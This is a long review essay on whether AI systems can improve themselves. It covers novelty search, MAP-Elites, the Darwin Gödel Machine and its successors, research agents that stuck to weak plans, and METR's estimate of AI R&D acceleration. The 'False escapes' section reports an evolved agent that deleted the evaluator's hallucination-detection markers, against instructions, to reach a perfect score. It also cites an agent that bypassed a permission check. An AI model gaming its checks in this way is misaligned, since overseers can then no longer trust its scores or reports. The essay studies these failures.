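As of November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still considered it an open question whether training can expand what a model solves. Several groups have found that models can solve fewer familiar mathematics problems after ordinary training than before, although Chen and colleagues show that changing which problems the model trains on can prevent this net loss. The evidence for expansion is stronger on unfamiliar tasks. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not apply to the much longer training runs at leading companies.

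The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in two. The model has gained an ability if we count only what it can do within 1,000 attempts, but not if we count everything the base model could ever produce. The argument that a program cannot build one more capable than itself relies on the same ambiguity.

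Such a change could also be a recursive gain by Sunehag's definition, because the next correct answer to a similar problem takes fewer samples. The same training can make other answers harder to find. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, concludes that systems can sometimes improve how they produce later updates, but that no study has yet demonstrated improvement that reliably accelerates.

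This loop needs at least a checker, a training method and a model that already succeeds occasionally. How often the model must succeed depends on the number of samples. With *N* samples per problem, the loop will usually miss a method that appears much less than once in *N* answers. More samples, graded scores and training on unsolved problems all help it find rarer methods. But BroRL had to generate 32 times as many answers per problem when it went from 16 samples to 512, and prolonged training on hard problems can make a model somewhat worse at easy ones.

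## Keeping weaker solutions, from the deceptive maze to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Training that rewards only successful answers can lose methods that a model may need later. Researchers who evolve robot controllers had a similar problem, and some dealt with it by keeping robots that scored badly. Their best-known test is a maze that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed, in which moving towards the goal leads into a dead end.

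### A maze where the objective misleads

A simulated robot has to get through the maze using only its sensors. A small neural network steers it, and evolution improves the network by mutation and selection. The obvious objective is to finish as close to the goal as possible. Suppose a dead end stops 2 metres short of the goal, while the only open route first leads 25 metres away from it. A robot that drives into the dead end scores far better than one that completes half of the correct route, so selection removes the second robot. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive because it leads the search in the wrong direction.

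Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new. The search stores some past end positions in an archive. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the *k* nearest end positions in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the robot's end position and the *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> are its nearest neighbours. With *k* = 3, a robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away, has a novelty of 0.2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, with neighbours 3, 4 and 5 metres away, has a novelty of 4. The second robot leaves more offspring, even if it is further from the goal. As more robots stop in the dead end, novelty there falls, so the search shifts to other parts of the maze.

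In 2011 Lehman and Stanley reported that novelty search solved their hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that minimised the distance to the goal solved it in 3. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compares both methods and surprise search on harder mazes. Surprise search rewards behaviour that departs from the trend of recent generations.

| Maze | Objective search | Novelty search | Surprise search |
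|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0 of 100 runs | 85 | 99 |
| Extremely hard | 0 of 100 runs | 48 | 67 |

Random search also failed in all 100 runs on the extremely hard maze, so novelty search does more than wander.

### When there are too many ways to be new

The main objection to novelty search is that it may never run out of useless novelties. The maze limits them because it has walls and the search records only the robot's end position, which is two numbers. If the search instead recorded the robot's position at ten moments, each behaviour would have 20 numbers. Even with ten possible values for each number, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> behaviours, and almost all of them would miss the goal. Lehman and Stanley saw a milder form of this problem when they opened the maze's outer wall. Robots could then keep finding new places outside it, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

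They replied that the space of behaviours is usually much smaller than the space of controllers, because many different controllers drive the robot to the same place. A designer can also choose a coarser description of behaviour, or reject robots that leave the maze. But someone then has to know which differences in behaviour matter. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) uses a person's judgement to help choose which candidates the search should build on.

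### One winner for each type

MAP-Elites, one of the methods behind AlphaEvolve's database, uses both novelty and the objective. It works as follows:

1. Choose some features of a solution, such as a robot's height and weight, and divide their possible values into cells.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random, then copy and mutate the solution in it.
3. Measure the copy's score and its features, which determine its cell.
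4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or contains a worse solution.

A solution therefore competes only with others of its own type. In the two-bit trap, suppose the feature is the number of ones. The strings 01 and 10 score 0, but they share a cell with no other strings, so one of them survives. Flipping its 0 then produces 11.

The same feature lets a search cross the gap in Jump. With 100 bits and a gap of 4, MAP-Elites flipping one random bit at a time takes fewer than 46,000 tests on average to get from a string with 50 ones to the global optimum, while the plain algorithm takes about 262 million. But if strings were sorted into cells by the number of ones in only their first ten bits, those in the valley would have to compete with better strings outside it, and the search would almost certainly get stuck.

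Extra features also make the archive harder to fill. Six features with ten divisions each give a million cells. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) notes that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations and proposes reducing them by using what the stored solutions have in common. High-performing solutions tend to lie in one part of genotype space even when they behave differently. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced MAP-Elites, warned against drawing firm conclusions from its early performance data.

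A search can also get out of the maze without an archive of types. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides the maze into regions and treats the reward in each region as a separate objective. Lexicase selection then chooses each parent by taking the objectives in random order and keeping only the best candidates on each. A robot that does best in one region can therefore reproduce despite a low total reward. With 16 or 64 objectives, this method outperformed MAP-Elites. However, dividing the maze into regions builds in the information that location matters, much as the cells in MAP-Elites do.

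### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea of an archive to programs that edit their own code. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed the introspection threshold.) Their system replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. They added the archive because a system that relies on tests could get stuck at a local optimum.

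Each candidate is a coding agent written in Python around a language model, and the first one had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite it completely. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
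4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more tasks and joins the archive, however low its score.

The chance of choosing agent *i* as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of its children that can edit code. With no children, an agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine children that can edit code, its weight drops to 0.05, so the two are almost equally likely to be the next parent. Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen unless it solves every task and so has nothing left to improve.

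### Results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (problems from real Python projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in six languages). The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks. OpenHands, a leading human-designed open-source agent, scored 51 per cent on the same SWE-bench tasks.

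On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to only 30.7 per cent. The first agent scored about the same on the sample and the full benchmark, so the sample was not unusually easy for it. Picking the top scorer out of many agents probably favoured one that was lucky on the sample or especially suited to it.

Three reduced versions show what the archive and self-editing contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
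|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row has no archive, and its score barely improved. Unlike a hill climber, it continues from the latest agent even when that agent is worse, and it cannot go back. Its failure therefore mainly shows that a search needs a way to undo bad changes. The version that always edits the best agent is a fairer test of whether weaker parents help. It resembles the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, and it finished about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

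These comparisons rest on few runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system solved four more of the 50 Polyglot tasks than the version that always edits the best agent.

The budgets were also unequal. One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. Part of the difference arose because the full system produced more agents that could edit code, and testing each of them on 60 tasks cost about $350. Nobody knows how well the reduced versions would have done with twice the money, or with two attempts each.

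### A winning line with two weaker ancestors

The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. Each had a later descendant that outperformed all its ancestors. A search that discarded every child worse than its parent would have lost this lineage.

Improvements in this lineage included a way to view selected lines of a file, a rule to try again if a fix changed only test files, and a tool that replaced one exact passage instead of overwriting the whole file. Many later agents descended from agent 24, which had the replacement tool. Other agents in the archive tried different designs for more precise editing, with very different results. Because the archive kept several of these designs, the search did not depend on the first one working well.

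However, the dips may have been noise in the scores rather than true valleys. An agent that solves 20 per cent of tasks on average will typically score about five percentage points too high or too low on a test of 60 tasks, so a child can appear worse than its parent by chance. A single ancestry also cannot show that the weaker steps were necessary, as with the harmful mutations in Avida. The comparison with always editing the best agent is better evidence, though it has the limits described above.

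### Predicting an agent's descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's own benchmark score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. For example, an agent might gain a few points by adding special-case rules that make its code harder to edit.

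Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its descendants pass 60 of 240. Agent B passes 20 of 60, and its descendants pass 130 of 240. A scores higher on its own, but its clade passes 30 per cent of all tests, compared with 50 per cent for B's. They call this measure clade metaproductivity, and their system would favour B.

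The measure is unreliable for a clade with few tests, so the system has to balance promising clades against uncertain ones. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that it does this by Thompson sampling. The system draws a random guess at each clade's true success rate and adds the next new agent to the clade with the highest guess. The guesses vary more for clades with fewer tests. They typically fall within 14 points of 50 per cent for a clade that has passed 5 of 10 tests, and within 3 points for one that has passed 150 of 300. A little-tested clade therefore occasionally gets a high guess, which gives the system a chance to find out how good that clade is.

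Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot, with less computing time. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew each agent's true clade metaproductivity could imitate the original Gödel machine. But that value depends on descendants that do not exist yet. The system can judge a new agent, which has no descendants, only by the agent's own test results, and Wang and colleagues found that these predict the value poorly.

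Other successors changed how agents propose edits. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a system that combines agents from different branches, much as crossover combines bit strings. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes one that compares several agents' attempts at the same task and uses the differences to guide the next change.

### Do the improvers get better?

In the version where the first agent makes every edit, only 26 of 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 41 of 80 in the full system. This is probably because the first agent had to overwrite whole files, while its descendants could change one passage at a time. Better tools for ordinary programming thus made later self-edits more reliable, which fits Sunehag's definition of recursive gain.

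But this was one SWE-bench run of each version, and the numbers are averages over the whole run, so they do not show that agents kept getting better at producing successors. A stronger test would give early and late agents the same budget and the same programs to improve, then compare the results over many runs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot edit much of its own improvement process, including its archive, its rule for choosing parents and the instructions o1 follows when suggesting improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes those instructions editable. The part of an agent that modifies other agents can also be modified, so an agent can change how it looks for improvements as well as how it solves tasks.

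To isolate the effect of this change, *Hyperagents* compares the editable version with one that keeps the original modifying agent throughout the run but still lets new agents change in other ways. If the editable version does better, the gain must come from changes to the improvement process or from chance. *Hyperagents* also compares the editable version with the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but that comparison is harder to interpret outside programming because people wrote the older system's instructions specifically for programming benchmarks.

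Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, set a stricter standard. What a system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improver must then use its gains to help produce its own next improvement. They found no robot study that isolated such an effect. Robots also cannot rely on an archive the way programs can. A computer can restore an old version of a program exactly, but restoring a robot's old software does not repair a broken gripper.

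### Evaluators that change with the agents

Better selection cannot help if the test no longer distinguishes good agents from better ones. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Alex Iacob and colleagues, addresses this by evolving the evaluators together with the agents. The evaluator stays the same during each phase, so scores within a phase are comparable. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator that is more accurate on examples with trusted answers can replace it. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores.

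Changing the evaluator changes the landscape. In the two-bit trap, a new evaluator that gave 01 a score of 1.5 would let a climber go from 00 to 01 and then to 11. A bad evaluator could give 00 a score of 3 and leave the climber there permanently. The trusted examples are meant to prevent such mistakes, but they can prevent them only for the kinds of work they cover.

Iacob and colleagues report that this method improved coding agents on both of their programming benchmarks, compared with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The method can also be used for work that a fixed test cannot score directly, such as writing scientific papers. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* reports that papers by the evolved writers had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times as high as those of the comparison agents, and that the evolved graders of mathematical proofs were 9 per cent more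 accurate. But AI judges decided which papers to accept, so the higher acceptance rates may partly reflect AI judges' preferences. The researchers call the work preliminary and say longer runs are needed.

One experiment also ran the search with an open model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, together with ChatGPT-5.5. The combination came close to ChatGPT-5.5's own performance at reviewing papers and cut the cost of the search's tokens by a factor of about 13.

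### False escapes

A search can also appear to leave a local optimum by exploiting its evaluator. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up results for tests it hadn't run. To detect this, the evaluator added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool without using it.

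Agents could score up to 2 points, and the system ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the invented results. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the evaluator had nothing to detect even though the model could still invent results.

Zhang and colleagues hid the code that checked for invented results while the agents edited themselves, and found that such exploits were more common when agents could see it. In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 received the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposed an improvement. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers.

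An archive cannot distinguish a false escape from a real one, since both appear as a higher score, but it makes the mistake easier to reverse. Agent 96 was still in the archive, so the search could resume from it once someone had discovered what agent 114 was doing. If no one notices the exploit, later agents may inherit it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check, earns a high score and stores the trick as a reusable skill.

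A new evaluator may also inherit and strengthen the old one's blind spots if it learns from work that the old one selected. The trusted examples in the Red Queen Gödel Machine guard against this, provided they do not come from the same selection process.

### A language model that stays the same

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, the agents changed their code but never the weights of their language models. Zhang and colleagues say that the models' abilities limit the system, and they leave retraining to future work because of its cost.

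*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the frozen model as a fixed outside resource. A fixed program with the same access to the model and test results could simulate the entire process, including the archive and all the self-edits. Self-editing therefore cannot solve tasks that are beyond every fixed program with those resources, though it can make solutions much easier to find.

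How far the improved code helps other models varies. These are the scores of the first and best agents when Zhang and colleagues changed the underlying model:

| Agents from | Model used for the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench run | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

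The SWE-bench agent's code helped a newer model even more than the one it evolved with. But the Polyglot agent, which evolved with o3-mini, lost almost all of its advantage with either Claude model. Much of its code may have made up for weaknesses that Claude did not have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models may need less of this supporting code on current benchmarks, but expect tools and external memory to remain useful for harder tasks.

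To get out of the maze, a search needs a record of where robots have finished and a way to measure the distance between two end positions. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs more competence from the start, because its first agent must be able to edit a working program without breaking it. Storing the weaker agents costs almost nothing. Most of the $22,000 went on running and testing agents, including many that never led to anything better.

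## AI research agents that kept to a weak plan

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program chooses which agent to build on next. An AI agent working alone on a research question must judge for itself whether its plan is failing and whether to repair it or start again, usually without a reliable score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, then spent days polishing weak papers.

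### Two unpublished questions

The questions came from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The first question was whether changing a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The second was how to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from their training examples, and the alarm had to detect this without knowing the correct answers.

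Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credit, a virtual machine and web access. The original limit was five days. Both agents finished early with papers that their own AI reviewer had rejected, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day.

The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results. It never tried the other two methods it had planned to compare. The alarm agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no alarm could gain an advantage from the model's internal workings, and kept to that conclusion although it had more than 100 hours left.

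### Fifteen rounds of rejection

Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document and a review form. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision ("dozens" in the study's introduction). It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the examples were hand-picked. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

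The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget, and the alarm agent spent about 41 per cent. The agents left a smaller share of their time unused. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before a deadline, and the alarm agent submitted its final version with two hours left.

The human experts rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 and the alarm paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, objected that the failure of a few signals does not show that no signal would work. He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried do fail. The agent was therefore right to drop them, but it should not have concluded that nothing else was worth trying.

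The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with human help on only one technical fault.

### A local optimum or an unused move?

If the only moves are revisions of the current draft, the alarm paper was close to a local optimum, since ten rounds of revision all ended in a "weak reject". But the agents could also start again by creating subagents with no record of the failed approaches. They routinely used subagents for other work, but rarely for a fresh start.

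The agents could have restarted without having to accept a worse paper. Each could have kept its old draft and submitted that if the new plan failed, much as an archive preserves earlier solutions. At the alarm agent's rate of spending, the money left over would have paid for another complete attempt.

The study therefore shows that the agents left moves unused, but not that those moves would have worked. A fresh copy of the same model might have had the same ideas and dropped them just as quickly. The personality agent did make one larger change on the last day, a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

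Weak tests may also have made good ideas look bad. Suppose a sound approach passes a small experiment 40 per cent of the time. An agent that drops an approach after one failed test will discard this one 60 per cent of the time, but an agent that drops it only if three independent tests all fail will discard it 22 per cent of the time. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so dropping ideas too early left them with the least interesting ones. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

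A failure counter like Rajabi and Witt's could force a restart after a set number of rejections, but simply instructing the agent to restart may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents not to start writing for 48 hours, but let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. After the pilot runs, they also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' software. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

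A restart rule also needs a reviewer that can recognise a better paper. The AI reviewer rejected two bad papers, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one. If it rejects everything, its verdicts form a plateau, and an agent cannot use them to tell which direction is better.

### The run with a second model

To check whether the problem came from OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. An outer loop gave the agent a new review and restarted its work whenever it stopped early. This agent also produced a paper with weak experiments and no new contribution, although it did find a suitable real-world dataset.

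The cause was partly different for GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money trying different hypotheses and began testing one at scale only when little remained. Unlike the first alarm agent, which had settled too early, it ran short of money to develop what it found, so more exploration alone would not have solved its problem.

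### What two papers can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents produced an acceptable paper half the time, they would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Two pilot runs without extended reasoning had similar problems, but they used the same two questions.

The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and some of the agents' records so others can check their interpretation.

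The study also had no human comparison at the same budget. The original authors had worked for months, so the study does not show that people would have written better papers in six days. The design may have encouraged the alarm agent's negative conclusion, because the agent had to write a paper and could not report that it had no answer.

The detailed records are better evidence of how these particular agents failed, because they show when each agent dropped an idea, how much money it had left and what its reviewer had told it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

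### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up research even if it cannot manage a project alone. The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees over about 11 weeks.

According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic invited METR to do the work while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment from AI companies but receives access to, and free use of, their models. It did criticise Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

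Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

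METR's main conclusion, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives further estimates, which vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period | Reported by |
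|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | thezvi |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | thezvi |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Answering took little effort, and faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

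### The dispute over diminishing returns

The writer Ramez Naam argues that such gains will not lead to runaway improvement. In an essay on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become more autonomous, but thinks that without a major conceptual breakthrough, each improvement will be harder than the last.

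The total improvement depends on the strength of the feedback. If each gain leads to another one fifth as large, the series (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on) adds up to only 1.25 times the first gain. The total grows without limit only if each gain leads to another at least as large, which happens once Burtsev's ratio reaches 1.

Naam also cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, its models achieved an 80 per cent success rate without help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. The figure for July was similar to the seven-month average. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. The tasks and companies differ, but the gap suggests that benchmarks make real research look easier than it is.

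The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that most of the acceleration comes from people using AI as an assistant, so progress can speed up even if models rarely finish long tasks alone. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns and no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

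thezvi goes further and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that the acceleration will continue. If a new set of tools doubled the speed of research once and then stopped improving, progress would remain twice as fast as before but would not keep accelerating. One year at double speed is consistent with both a temporary boost and the start of a self-sustaining process, so METR's estimate does not settle the dispute.

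### Speed is not escape

Even sustained acceleration would not show that AI can leave a failing line of research. On Jump, a climber that runs twice as many tests per second reaches 96 ones in half the time, but this speed does not show whether it can flip the last four zeros together. Anthropic's index has the same limitation, because it measures performance on tasks that people have already defined and can grade.

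The change of direction may also come from people. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Faster engineering could still help a laboratory escape a local optimum, because its researchers can test more ideas when each experiment takes fewer resources. In that case, the system that escapes includes both the people and the AI.

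A direct test would start agents on plans that experts know are poor, using questions that have a better answer. It would compare three groups with the same budget: agents free to choose, agents whose software forces them to restart, and human researchers. Experts would grade each paper without knowing which group wrote it.

If forced restarts produced better papers, the agents could have improved their work by restarting but failed to choose to. If the papers were no better, even restarting would be inadequate for that model, and the case for a local optimum would be stronger. Distinguishing a success rate of 10 per cent from one of 40 per cent would take about 32 runs per group by the usual statistical standards. At Kirgis and colleagues' budget, model use for both groups would cost up to $192,000. The experiment would also need GPU time and days of expert grading.

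To find out whether the ability to escape local optima is improving, researchers would have to repeat the test with later models at the same budget. Inside a company, they could trace major changes of direction to the person or model that proposed them. METR already had access to records that attribute progress to particular staff.

The two Opus 4.8 agents spent between $1,000 and $1,300 on model use, and neither escaped its weak plan. Both had enough to make another attempt, including money, saved drafts and subagents that could start afresh. But they could not tell when a plan was no longer worth repairing, and it is unknown whether a simple restart rule could make up for that.
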